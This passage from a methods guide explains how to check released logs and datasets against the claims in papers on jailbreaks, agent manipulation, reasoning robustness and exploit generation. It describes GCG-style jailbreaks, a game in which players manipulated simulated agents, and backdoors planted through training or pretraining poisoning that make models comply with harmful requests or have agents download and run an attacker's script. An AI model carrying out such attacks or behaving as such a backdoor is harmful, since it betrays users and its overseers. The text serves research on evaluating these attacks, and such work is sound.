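The gap between the two bounds is (n − m)/n, the share of rows missing. The bounds don't require rows to be missing at random, but they do assume that the released rows are among the original n, that their verdicts have not changed, and that each row stands for one goal. If the file has a row for every try, the reader has to combine the tries for each goal first.

In an invented example, a paper reports that its attack succeeded on 164 of 200 prompts, or 82%. The released log has only 160 rows, of which 120 (75%) are successes. The success rate over all 200 prompts could range from 120/200, or 60%, if the 40 missing rows were all failures, to 160/200, or 80%, if they were all successes. The reported 82% is outside this range because it would require 44 successes in the 40 missing rows.

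The log and the paper therefore cannot both be right about the same experiment, but the arithmetic doesn't show which is wrong. The judge may have changed after the log was saved, or the released log may be from an earlier run. The mismatch also doesn't refute the claim that successful attacks exist, since any of the 120 logged successes may be genuine.

If the invented paper had reported 78%, that figure would be compatible with the released rows only if 36 of the 40 missing rows were successes, a rate of 90% compared with 75% in the released rows. If 40 rows were removed at random from a dataset with 156 successes in 200, they would include at least 36 successes only about 3% of the time. Such a result would justify emailing the authors, though it is not a contradiction.

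The same method works on real exclusions. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, the agents passed off a broken result as a genuine finding of "no data" in 224 of the 396 runs left after exclusions, or 56.6%. Over all 480 runs, the rate is between 46.7% if none of the 84 excluded runs did this and 64.2% if all of them did. The broad finding that agents often do this therefore holds whatever happened in the excluded runs.

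Comparisons between models can be much more fragile. *ManagerBench* (2025) asks models to choose between two options, one of them safe, and counts any other reply as an error. Most models gave such replies less than 5% of the time, but one version of Gemini did so 44.51% of the time. If a reader treats those replies as missing, the upper and lower bounds on the rate of safe choices are more than 44 points apart for that model, compared with less than five for most other models. *ManagerBench* rightly advises caution about the Gemini result.

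To check a causal claim, the reader needs bounds on the success rate both with and without the attack. Suppose the invented experiment also included a run of the 200 prompts without the attack, and the release logs 10 successes in 180 rows. The baseline rate is then between 5% and 15%, so the effect is between 60 − 15 = 45 and 80 − 5 = 75 points, and the attack clearly does something. If the release held only 80 baseline rows, with the same 10 successes, the baseline could be anywhere from 5% to 65%, and the effect anywhere from −5 to 75 points. The causal claim would no longer follow from the counts, even though the attack data are unchanged, because too few baseline rows were released.

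### Reading the denominator from a percentage

When a release includes no log, the published percentages still limit the possible number of rows. A percentage calculated from 50 prompts must be a multiple of 2%, for example, so a reported 47% cannot have come from 50 prompts.

This check is useful when a paper is unclear about its denominator. *JPS* (2025) presents an attack on models that accept images as well as text. Besides the ASR, it reports how often the response fulfils the attacker's purpose. One passage defines this figure as a share of all the test requests, and another as a share of the responses already counted as successes. Without the attack, one model had an ASR of 6.0% on HarmBench's 200 requests, or 12 successes, and a fulfilment rate of 6.5%. No whole number of responses is 6.5% of 12, but 13 is 6.5% of 200, so the published table must use all 200 requests as the denominator.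 At least one response must also have fulfilled the attacker's purpose according to one judge without counting as a success according to the other.

### Prompts kept because the model refused once

Many authors remove some prompts before the attack begins. They send each harmful request once, unaltered, and keep only those the model refuses, because a later success can't be attributed to the jailbreak if the model already answers without it. Every kept prompt then has a recorded failure without the attack, which looks like a no-attack baseline of zero.

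A filter that keeps only the requests a model refused in a single run without an attack can still let through requests the model sometimes answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A request that the model answers 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing the filter. The model will still answer it 10% of the time in the next run, so it can be counted as a "success" even without an attack.

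The filter's effect on a whole dataset depends on how much the prompts differ in their chance of being answered. A model might answer 100 of 1,000 requests on the first run, which would look the same in either of two cases. If the model always answers those 100 and never answers the other 900, the filter works perfectly, and a second run of the kept prompts gives no successes. If the model instead answers every request 10% of the time, the filter removes 100 prompts by chance, and a second run of the remaining 900 gives about 90 successes, again 10%.

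In general, let f be the average chance that the model answers a request without the attack, and v the variance of that chance across requests. The expected success rate of the kept prompts in a second run, still without the attack, is

f − v/(1 − f)

This is at most f. It equals f when all requests are alike (v = 0), and it is zero when, for each request, the model either always answers or never answers.

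Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). A judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label. Some of this variation comes from the judge, but one response is still a weak basis for calling a prompt "refused".

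A model that refuses a request once may still comply on another try. For their Llama 2 baseline, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unaltered requests once. None succeeded, so all 50 would have passed the filter. When they sent the same requests 100 times each at the same temperature, the Qwen3 judge found at least one success for half of them. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. An attack that allows many tries per prompt could have recorded these successes even if the attack itself had no effect.

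Neyroud and Corley (2026) used this kind of filter in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, which adapts GCG, the automated search described earlier, to LLaDA. LLaDA drafts its whole response at once and refines it instead of writing one word after another. Without an attack, the base model "refused" 487 of the 520 AdvBench requests (93.65%). Neyroud and Corley kept only the refused requests, because the others needed no attack, and drew 50 of the refused ones for the final experiment. Changing words within the request worked substantially better than appending a string to it.

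By the formula above, trying each of the 50 unaltered prompts once more should succeed at most about 6.35% of the time, or for about three prompts. The filter therefore cannot explain a high success rate for an attack that gets only one try per prompt. But the more successful version could test up to 125 altered prompts per request, 25 in each of five rounds, and it stopped as soon as one worked. The main text reports no run in which the 50 unaltered prompts got the same number of tries. If the model always gave the same output for the same prompt, resending it would achieve nothing, and the better comparison would be a set of arbitrary small edits.

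Neyroud and Corley counted any output that was not harmful as a refusal, including nonsense, unrelated text and repetitions of the prompt. The base model was not trained to follow instructions, so some of the 50 prompts may have passed the filter because the model rambled rather than refused. If the model later gives a harmful answer to an altered version of one of these prompts, that answer is real, but the attack may not have overcome a refusal.

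The filter also means that the success rate covers only the AdvBench requests that the model refused once. A reader can bound the rate over all of AdvBench with the missing-row bounds, treating the 33 excluded requests as missing. If an attack succeeded on 60% of the other 487, its rate over all 520 would be between 56% (if it failed on all 33) and 63% (if it succeeded on all 33).

One figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with 50 prompts. Neyroud and Corley report two success rates for the word-changing attack, one for the final prompt and one for any prompt along the way, and put the difference at 11 percentage points. Two rates over the same 50 prompts must differ by a multiple of 2 points. Five prompts out of 45 would give a difference of about 11. A few runs may have dropped out, this attack may have used a different number of prompts, or the figure may be a mistake. The row-level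 log would quickly show which.

### A weaker dataset with the right number of rows

A release can have every row the paper leads a reader to expect and still differ from the data the paper used. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks through a game in which 947 people tried to manipulate ten simulated AI agents, such as a travel planner and a legal assistant. The players produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful attacks on seven models and picked the seven attacks with the highest average score for each agent at each of three levels of defence. They used the resulting 210 attacks to compare 34 models in a benchmark called b³.

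The public dataset leaves out the 210 most effective attacks, partly to limit misuse and partly to make it harder for companies to tune their models to the benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully an attack achieves its aim, the attacks in the open data average 0.18, while the 210 withheld attacks average 0.56.

A row count would not reveal the substitution. In the paper's design, each of the ten agents faces 21 attacks at three levels of defence, which makes 630 combinations. The public dataset from Lakera, the security company behind the game, also has 630 rows. The code's documentation, Inspect Evals' *b3*, explains that each attack appears three times, once for each level. Counting rows would therefore make m equal to n, as if nothing were missing. If none of the original 210 attacks is in the public file, m should be zero, and the bounds on the original result run from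 0% to 100%.

Bazinska and colleagues disclose all this in the paper, and the dataset's name ends in "weak". But the Inspect Evals documentation doesn't mention the withheld attacks. According to the documentation, the code produced the paper's results, and one script will give the "exact same results" with the same models. Somebody who follows these instructions with the public data should expect much lower scores, and could wrongly conclude that the published results were exaggerated. The program accepts a different dataset file, so a researcher with access to the original attacks could test whether the code reproduces the published results.

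Outsiders can use the weaker attacks to check roughly which models are more secure, but not how often the strongest attacks succeed. Bazinska and colleagues repeated their ranking of models after discarding every attack that had scored above 0.75 on any model, and most of the order stayed the same, although attack quality affected the ranking more than their other choices did. To let readers check the results for the strongest attacks, the authors could identify each withheld attack by an anonymous number and publish its score on every model. Readers could then recompute the averages without seeing any attack text, though they would have to trust the individual scores.

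### The unexplained gap in JPS

Sometimes a user gets a much lower rate than the paper reports, and nobody has established why. *JPS* reports an ASR of 92.0% to 93.1% for three models on MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 harmful requests. A user of the code wrote to the authors that repeated runs on the same benchmark gave far lower results. For MiniGPT-4, one of the three models, the paper reports 92.0%, but the user's five runs averaged 44.8% with one automated judge and about 51% with another. The runs differed from one another by only a few points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

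Another user got 98% on a set of AdvBench requests but 51% on MM-SafetyBench, with the same judge for both. This user had replaced the image from which the attack starts, so the test was not an exact reproduction. Still, the 98% is in line with the HarmBench rates in *JPS*, which range from 89.5% to 98.0%. This suggests that the released code works and that the problem is specific to MM-SafetyBench. *JPS* describes using AdvBench requests to build its images and prompts, so a drop on other requests would not be surprising in itself, but the paper reports no such drop.

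Missing rows are unlikely to explain the gap between 92% and 44.8%. If MiniGPT-4 really complied with 44.8% of the 1,680 requests, or about 753, then the published results would have to be missing about 860 rows, all of them failures, to reach 92%. The percentages also suggest that both sets of results are complete, because they correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 1,680. The published 92.02% is 1,546 requests, and the first user's individual results, such as 43.15% and 48.21%, also match whole numbers.

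The choice of judge is a more likely explanation. The paper used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for this benchmark, while the averages of 44.8% and 51% come from Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. MM-SafetyBench also seems to contain many requests that models answer readily. In the paper's own tests, plain requests without any attack scored 36.7% to 46.3% on MM-SafetyBench and 6.0% to 14.5% on HarmBench. Judges can easily disagree about whether an answer to a borderline request is harmful. But a different image, model version or setting could also be responsible, and these reports do not show which is.

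The dispute matters most for the causal claim. MiniGPT-4 scored 46.3% on MM-SafetyBench without the attack, according to the paper. If its true rate with the attack were around 45% or 50%, the attack would add almost nothing on this benchmark. We can't conclude that yet, because GPT-4o-mini judged the responses behind the 46.3% figure, while other judges produced the lower attack rates. Either side could reduce this uncertainty by releasing its 1,680 responses with the attack and its 1,680 without it, so that one judge could score them all.

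## When the released test changes something other than the paper says

A release can contain every row and still test something the paper doesn't describe. A paper may say that its test changes the persona in a prompt, one step in a model's reasoning, a training example, a document or a piece of software. If the released test changes something else, either as well or instead, the measured effect may be real but have a different cause from the one the paper gives.

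Suppose an edit changes the intended target T and also some other feature O. Then

measured effect = effect of T + effect of O + effect of having both together

Testing more prompts measures the combined effect of T and O more precisely, but doesn't show how much each contributes. A large combined effect doesn't show this either, because O can be responsible for nearly all of it. The only way to find out is to run a version of the test in which only one of them changes.

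Arithmetic questions give the clearest examples. They have known answers, so a reader can check whether an edit changed the correct one.

### An "irrelevant" sentence that changes the problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Their GSM-NoOp test added a statement that was supposed to be irrelevant to the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

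GSM-NoOp is a robustness test, not an attack, since nobody is trying to make the model do something forbidden. But like many attack claims, its causal claim is that a specified kind of edit makes the model fail. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the test contained 50 sets of 100 questions. Apple never released them, so outsiders can read only the added statements in the three examples in Apple's paper.

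*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a March 2026 attempt to re-create the test. The experimenters took 1,000 questions from the part of GSM-Symbolic that Apple did release. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the three published examples and asked it to add one plausible but irrelevant numerical statement to each question, which produced 945 usable items. GPT-5.5 and Opus itself then labelled each statement as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

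GPT-5.5 passed only 117 of the 945 statements (12.4%). One that passed mentioned a discount on purchases of 50 or more, which was irrelevant because the customer was buying a different quantity. One that failed said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A careful solver might well subtract three points, but that would be wrong according to the answer key.

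With all the statements included, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in Apple's paper. When only the audited statements were used, the drop was between 0 and 2 percentage points for the three models tested, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. One of the three was the version of GPT-4o current when Apple's paper came out, so newer models can't fully explain the smaller drop. With only 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, sampling error is around four points either way, which could hide a modest real effect but not a drop of 32 points.

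The two auditors often disagreed. Opus kept 36% of the statements, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement reflects GPT-5.5's stricter selection. If the kappa refers to the decision to keep or discard, the two agreed on about 73% of statements, and their different pass rates limited kappa to at most about 0.40. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so the result doesn't depend on using the stricter auditor.

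A language model wrote the new distractors, and they may differ from Apple's. The similar drop before the audit suggests that the two sets were alike, but two sets can produce the same drop for different reasons.

The auditors were also language models, so a statement that confuses the tested models may seem ambiguous to them too. The audit would then remove exactly the statements that are irrelevant but hard to ignore. Some of the rejected examples do look harmless, such as one that gives the weight of the same bags last season, which most people would probably disregard. People could settle this by solving the rejected questions. If their answers differed, the questions were ambiguous, but if nearly all of them agreed with the answer key, the models had failed.

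The re-creation therefore shows that a set of supposedly irrelevant statements can produce a drop as large as Apple's even though the clearly irrelevant ones have almost no effect. Whether this happened in Apple's own test is unknown, and only the original questions could show it. If it did, the row doesn't prove that the failure exists, let alone what causes it, because the model's "error" may not be an error where a statement changes the correct answer.

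### A human check on an attack of the same kind

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) attacked models by adding text to maths problems, and they checked what their edits had changed. An attacker model revised each problem for up to 20 rounds, until DeepSeek V3 got it wrong. This succeeded for 574 of 1,618 problems, and a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, also got 114 of the altered problems wrong.

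People then read the altered problems behind R1's apparent errors. Only 60% still meant the same as the original, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves 48%, or roughly 55 of the 114, as successful attacks. An automatic comparison with the original answer key would have counted about twice as many.

Rajeev and colleagues then chose three triggers, fixed pieces of text that could be added after any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. They describe all three as irrelevant, but the last one suggests an answer. R1's reported error rate was 2.0 times its normal rate with the third trigger and 1.0 times with the second. If the triggers are numbered in the order of the paper's examples, the suggested answer doubled R1's errors and the cat fact had no effect, although the abstract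 says that the cat fact more than doubles them. These ratios are based on very few errors, because R1's normal error rate was 1.5%, or three or four of the 225 test problems.

Researchers knew about this problem before chatbots. In *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), adding words to a claim made a fact-checking model change its verdict, but the most effective words seem to have worked partly by reversing the claim's meaning. The attack became weaker when the search for such words also had to preserve meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking human judges directly whether an edit preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Many earlier studies had asked only how similar the two texts were, which can miss a reversed meaning because a sentence stays very similar when "not" is added.

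### Larger numbers in the released questions

Apple did release the main GSM-Symbolic questions, in which only the names and numbers differ from the originals. Models scored lower on these variants, and the paper again attributes the drop to weak reasoning. An appendix addresses the possible objection that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, saying that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly".

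Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested that statement on the released data. They extracted the integers from the 100 original questions and the 5,000 variants and found that the variants' numbers were systematically larger. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 12 percentage points (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12), far more than chance would produce. The released variants therefore differed from the originals in both the familiarity of the text and the size of the numbers.

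They also re-ran the comparison on 20 models with publicly available weights. The 50 variants of one question are not independent, so the statistical model gave each original question its own level of difficulty. Only eight of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change between originals and variants. To separate out the arithmetic, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of how large the numbers in each question were:

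γ = sum of log₁₀(n) over the integers n in the question

A question containing 20 and 300 scores about 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8. When the analysis included γ, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For phi-2, one of the eight, the difference also disappeared when the model wrote Python code and a computer did the sums, as one would expect if phi-2's trouble was arithmetic.

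This shows that the explanation in *GSM-Symbolic* isn't the only one, and that it probably fails for some of the models. The variants may still have affected the other 12 models, since a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a small drop. The researchers also tested no model above 30 billion parameters. Długosz and colleagues could find this out because the questions were public. The same check isn't possible for GSM-NoOp, whose questions aren't public.

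### Editing the answer instead of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether a model relies on that reasoning by corrupting some of the steps, feeding the text back and measuring how far accuracy falls. An attacker who can edit the reasoning could corrupt it in the same way to cause harm. In either case, it matters whether the edit changed the reasoning or the answer written at the end of it.

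Solutions in GSM8K usually end with a sentence giving the answer, so an experiment that corrupts the last third of a solution also corrupts that sentence. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third, and the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer sentence, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the last steps of reasoning were crucial.

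Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer sentence separately, with 300 questions in each condition. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer at these rates:

| | Correct answer sentence | Wrong answer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

A wrong answer sentence lowers the score by 60 points when the reasoning is sound and by 93 when it is corrupted. Corrupted reasoning lowers the score by only 5 points when the answer sentence is correct, but by 38 when that sentence is wrong. These figures support Garcia's conclusion that the answer sentence dominates, but the 38-point drop shows that the reasoning also affected the model's output. Changing both at once would have shown only a combined drop of 98 points.

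The effect also depends on the model. When sound reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model followed the wrong answer every time, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so in 1% of cases. Much larger models may not behave like the small ones.

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed one digit in a 15-digit product at the end of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and left the steps as they were. R1 then adopted the wrong product, although it had previously solved the same multiplication correctly. The paper's title places the manipulation in the "ending tokens", but a later author could easily cite the paper as evidence that tampering with a model's reasoning steps misleads it. When Cui and colleagues also altered the structure of the tampered reasoning, for example by deleting the model's reflection on its work, the models were less likely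 to adopt the wrong number. The experiment used six word problems and some randomly generated sums, which are enough to show that the effect can happen but too few to estimate how often.

### Scripts that test another flaw

The patched-software test described earlier comes from Chen's August 2026 audit, which is about software exploits produced by language models, not attacks on the models.

Chen searched the literature from 2023 onwards and found 104 papers in which models or agents validated real software flaws, 59 of which had a public artifact that could be reached. Chen ran the artifacts of 18 papers and, in much more detail, all 102 cases from one benchmark by Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino. Each case has a folder named with the flaw it is meant to exploit, using the flaw's number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

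In 58 of the 102 cases (56.9%), the CVE number in the script differed from the one in the folder's name. Sometimes this was more than a labelling error. For example, one folder for a flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow contained a script that triggered a different TensorFlow flaw. In other cases the wrong number may be left over from a copied file, so each of the 58 needs a close reading to establish whether the flaw was substituted. Someone who only checked that the script ran and printed a success message would have missed all 58 mismatches.

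#### Repairs that leave the attack alone

Old research code often fails to start, and whoever fixes it can change the experiment by accident. Chen therefore ran every artifact unmodified first (R0). If that failed, Chen allowed R1 repairs, which could change only the environment, for example by installing a missing library or redirecting a dead download address to an archive. They could not change the exploit, the program that detects success or the definition of success. Ten of the 18 papers' artifacts completed their workflow at R0, and one more did after an R1 repair. The repairs took between 7 and 132 seconds.

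The rule exists because a rewritten exploit that works is evidence about the rewritten version, not the original. It is harder to apply to language models, where the boundary between attack and environment is less clear. A chat template looks like part of the environment, but it changes the text the model receives. In Beyer and colleagues' GCG experiments, described earlier, removing the system message alone lowered the attack success rate by 30 points. A sensible version of the rule would therefore allow reinstalling a library but treat the template, system message and sampling settings as part of the attack.

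#### Levels of evidence

Before running the cases, Chen wrote down what each flaw should make the software do. The audit then graded the evidence with four checks, which the paper labels G1, G2, G3a and G3b:

| Check | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Does the run give any sign of success, such as a crash? | Yes in 34 of 87 runs |
| G2 | Does the sign match the behaviour expected of this flaw? | Yes in 23 of the 34 |
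| G3a | Does the sign disappear when the input is harmless? | 9 yes, 7 no, 3 without a verdict |
| G3b | Does the sign disappear on the patched software? | 10 yes, 20 no, 3 could not be built |

A case is rated E1, strict confirmation, if it passes G2 and both controls. It is rated E2 if it passes G2 and the harmless-input test but has no patched-software result, and E3 if the evidence is less complete. Only two cases reached E1.

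Chen carried out the G3a check on 19 cases and seven failed, which is often reported as 7 of 19. Three of the 19 gave no verdict, two of them because the flaw had no meaningful harmless input, so the failure rate among usable tests is 7 of 16.

Several scripts failed because they produced the success signal themselves. The OpenSSL script described earlier crashed the program directly, and another printed its success message unconditionally. Other scripts reported failure when the attack had worked. In a script for the Log4j flaw, the payload ran successfully, but the detector looked for a file that the payload never created.

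Overall, the scripts' success messages were almost worthless as evidence about the named flaw. They accompanied six of the ten signals that disappeared on patched software (60%) and 11 of the 20 that persisted (55%).

More than two of the exploits may have been genuine. Of the 23 cases that passed G2, two passed both controls, 14 failed at least one, and the other seven lacked a verdict on one or both. Some of the failures on patched software are also doubtful. They involve old operating systems whose package sources no longer carried the fix, so the supposedly patched version may still have had the flaw. Chen calls the results exploratory, and all the case-level evidence comes from a single benchmark, so other collections of exploits could do much better or worse.

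A crash that also occurs on patched software is a real crash, and may reveal a different bug. But it isn't evidence that the script exploited the flaw it is labelled with, so it can't count towards a success rate for that flaw.

### Finding which part of the prompt does the work

Jailbreak researchers have no patched model to test against, so they have to vary the prompt. The first step with a released dataset is to compare each source prompt with its altered version and list every difference, including length, position, formatting and any new numbers or hints. The paper usually names only one. As with the gender swaps in medical questions described earlier, a good control edit keeps as many of the differences as possible but leaves out the one to which the paper attributes the result.

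#### Random edits of the same kind

*Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (2023) tested edits designed to exploit shortcuts that models take when answering questions about a text. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the sentence containing the answer, or add a sentence or two, without telling it about the shortcuts. If these untargeted edits had caused as many errors as the targeted ones, the shortcuts could not have explained the errors.

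The random edits need as many attempts as the attack. If an attack tries 100 altered prompts and reports the best one, the control should also try 100 random edits and report the best one.

#### Edits of the same length

Making a prompt longer can cause errors whatever text is added. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a running count over a long series of steps. It miscounted in all 20 runs where the researchers inserted blocks of irrelevant text, and in none of the 20 runs without them. Without this control, a researcher who inserted meaningful text might have attributed the errors to its meaning.

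There is less evidence on jailbreaks, but it points the other way. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) changed features of jailbreak prompts, such as the number of steps in the task, and compared the results with prompts lengthened by padding tokens. The padding had a negligible or negative effect on the attack success rate, while the targeted changes raised it substantially, so length alone is unlikely to explain the increase. However, padding tokens are unusual input that a model may largely ignore, and ordinary sentences on an unrelated subject would be a more demanding control.

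#### Edits with the same meaning

A paraphrase should work about as well as the original prompt if the attack depends on the prompt's meaning, and less well if it depends on the exact wording. Paraphrasing can also show which part of a text an effect depends on. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), replacing the digits in a model's written reasoning with number words lowered accuracy by 2.4%, and paraphrasing the arithmetic operators changed nothing. The errors were concentrated in questions where the final answer had been spelled out, so the rest of the rewording seems to have been harmless.

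Whoever writes the paraphrases can introduce differences the test didn't intend. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) compares harmless rewording, irrelevant insertions and deliberate errors, and uses one model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, to write all the interventions that depend on the context. This makes it less likely that a difference between those edits comes only from a change of writer.

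*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) combines several of these controls. The researchers rewrote 900 quantitative problems in six emotional tones, such as anger and joy, and tested 18 models. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Unemotional paraphrases caused no such drop, so rewording alone doesn't explain it. The researchers also used the system that had written the emotional versions to make them neutral again, and most of the lost accuracy returned. If the emotional versions had lost essential numbers, making them neutral again could not have restored the right answers.

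They also checked the content directly. After an automated check, a model judge and a human review, they found that the rewriting had altered the mathematics in 0.8% to 1.4% of cases. Even if each of those cases turned a right answer into a wrong one, they would lower the score by at most 1.4 points. That could be most of a 2-point drop but only a small part of a 10-point one.

Strengthening an edit can also change a problem's content. In one version of the rewriting system, Dokme and colleagues could increase the emotional intensity. At the most extreme setting, only 0.2% of the rewritten problems passed the automated check that their numbers and quantities were preserved. A researcher who tested that setting without checking the content would have reported a very effective emotional attack, when almost every problem had lost some of its information.

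#### Reading the controls together

In an invented example, a paper says that a persona makes a model answer harmful requests. Under otherwise identical conditions, the attack success rate is 5% for the plain requests, 60% with the persona, and 45% with unrelated text of the same length. The attack adds 55 points, but unrelated text adds 40, which leaves 15 for the persona. If a paraphrase of the persona scores only 46%, most of those 15 points depend on the exact wording. The attack works, but the persona's meaning accounts for only about 1 of the 55 points.

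A control can also add an effect. In some of Garcia's tests, a placeholder sentence about verifying the computation replaced the answer sentence. Phi-3-mini then gave 58 of 100 answers with the wrong sign, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model gave 94. Corrupting the end of the solution improved their scores because it damaged the placeholder. Garcia found the problem and tried a more neutral sentence. Researchers can catch such faults by running the control without the edit under study and reading some of the responses.

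Some attacks change the form of a request so much that no small edit is a fair comparison, for example by putting the whole request into a cipher. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, compared models' internal activity in attacked and clean runs of the same tasks, with 500 pairs for each combination of 40 attacks and five models. Because the underlying task is the same, the difference between paired runs comes from the attack, including any encoding it uses. To calibrate their attack detector, they also used harmless inputs that look like attacks, including encoded text, very long passages and quotations from untrusted sources. Jailbreak researchers can borrow this idea by sending harmless requests in the same cipher as the attack. If the model answers those with nonsense and the judge still records successes, the cipher is causing the judge's errors.

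## Comparing the attack with no attack at all

A padded or paraphrased control helps show which part of an altered prompt causes the outcome. The no-attack baseline shows how often the outcome would have happened anyway. Subtracting that rate from the success rate with the attack gives the attack's effect, but if the two runs differ in any other way, the result includes the effect of that difference too. Keeping the inputs and the model the same mostly requires care. The budget and the judge are harder to match, and published comparisons have made mistakes with both.

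### Harmful answers without the trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can later set off with a trigger, such as a particular word in the prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against backdoors in models that, like LLaDA, draft a whole response at once and then refine it. One of the backdoors makes the model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger word in front of each request, the backdoored LLaDA complied with 89 of 100 requests, according to a language-model judge. Without the trigger, it still complied with 18 of the same 100, so the trigger raised the compliance rate by 71 percentage points.

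The same backdoor in another model, Dream, succeeded 87% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. The trigger raised the success rate by 84 points, a larger effect than in LLaDA, although the LLaDA backdoor succeeded slightly more often when the trigger was present.

With 100 requests, the sampling error on LLaDA's 71-point increase is between 9 and 13 points either way. The exact figure depends on how many of the 18 requests that succeeded without the trigger also succeeded with it. The totals don't show this, but a log with one row per request would.

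For the other backdoors in the study, such as one that inserts a malicious command into code, the rate without the trigger was between 0% and 4%. A model rarely does such things by accident, so the raw success rate is close to the effect. (The paper's appendix says this rate was zero everywhere except for the harmful-request backdoor, but its own table lists 2% and 4% for two other backdoors in Dream.)

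Wang and colleagues attribute the 18% to LLaDA's existing tendency to answer some harmful requests. This is plausible, but removing the trigger can't confirm it, because the poisoned training changed the model's weights and may have made it refuse less often in general. Sending the same 100 requests to an unpoisoned LLaDA would distinguish the two explanations. If the unpoisoned model answered 18, their explanation would be right. If it answered only 5, the poisoning would have added 13 points even without the trigger, and its full effect would be 84 points.

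Another of the paper's results strengthens the case for this control. The defence removes a backdoor by training the model to respond to a prompt with the trigger as it previously responded without it. This should have reduced LLaDA's compliance to about 18%, but it fell to 5%, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The extra training may have made the model more cautious, or it may have undone some general damage from the poisoning. Dream's compliance fell to 4%, close to the expected 3%.

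### Clean models as a baseline

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing kind of control in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on web text in which up to 0.1% of the data was poisoned documents. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes command-line commands. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever its input contains a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters planted in text the agent reads, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name.

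The researchers also put one unpoisoned model of each size through the same training. These clean models serve the same purpose as the patched software in Chen's audit. The researchers also ran the poisoned models on the rare-string tasks without the string, sometimes replacing it with a neutral identifier and keeping the surrounding text. The table gives the share of tasks on which the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

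| Training data | Without the rare string | With the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Poisoned | At most 1.0% | 10.5% |

The top row shows that the rare string has no effect on a model trained without the poison. The bottom row shows that the poisoned model seldom produces the command when the string is absent. The outcome therefore depends on the combination of poison and trigger, which has an effect of at least 9.5 points.

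One clean model per size is a sufficient baseline here, because an output counts as a success only if it contains the attacker's web address, which a clean model has never seen and could hardly guess. Otherwise, one model would often be too few, since training the same model again can give quite different results. The 10.5%, for example, is an average over three training runs that ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

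The evidence about the file-path trigger is less complete. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of these prompts and the clean models on none, so the poison is responsible. But the prompts were requests to set up machines or software, while the trigger-free tests used other command-line tasks. For the rare-string set, the researchers deliberately excluded download and installation requests, which might set off the behaviour by themselves. Part of the 92.7% may therefore come from the type of request rather than the name in the path. No one has yet run a closer control, which would keep the setup requests and put a different company's name in each path.

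### How repeated tries raise the success rate

Suppose a model complies with a certain request with probability p each time, and the tries are independent. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all K tries fail is (1 − p)^K. So

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, a single try succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises to 9.6% with 10 tries, 39.5% with 50, and 98% with 392. If a model sometimes complies with a request, anyone who repeats that request often enough will eventually succeed without using an attack.

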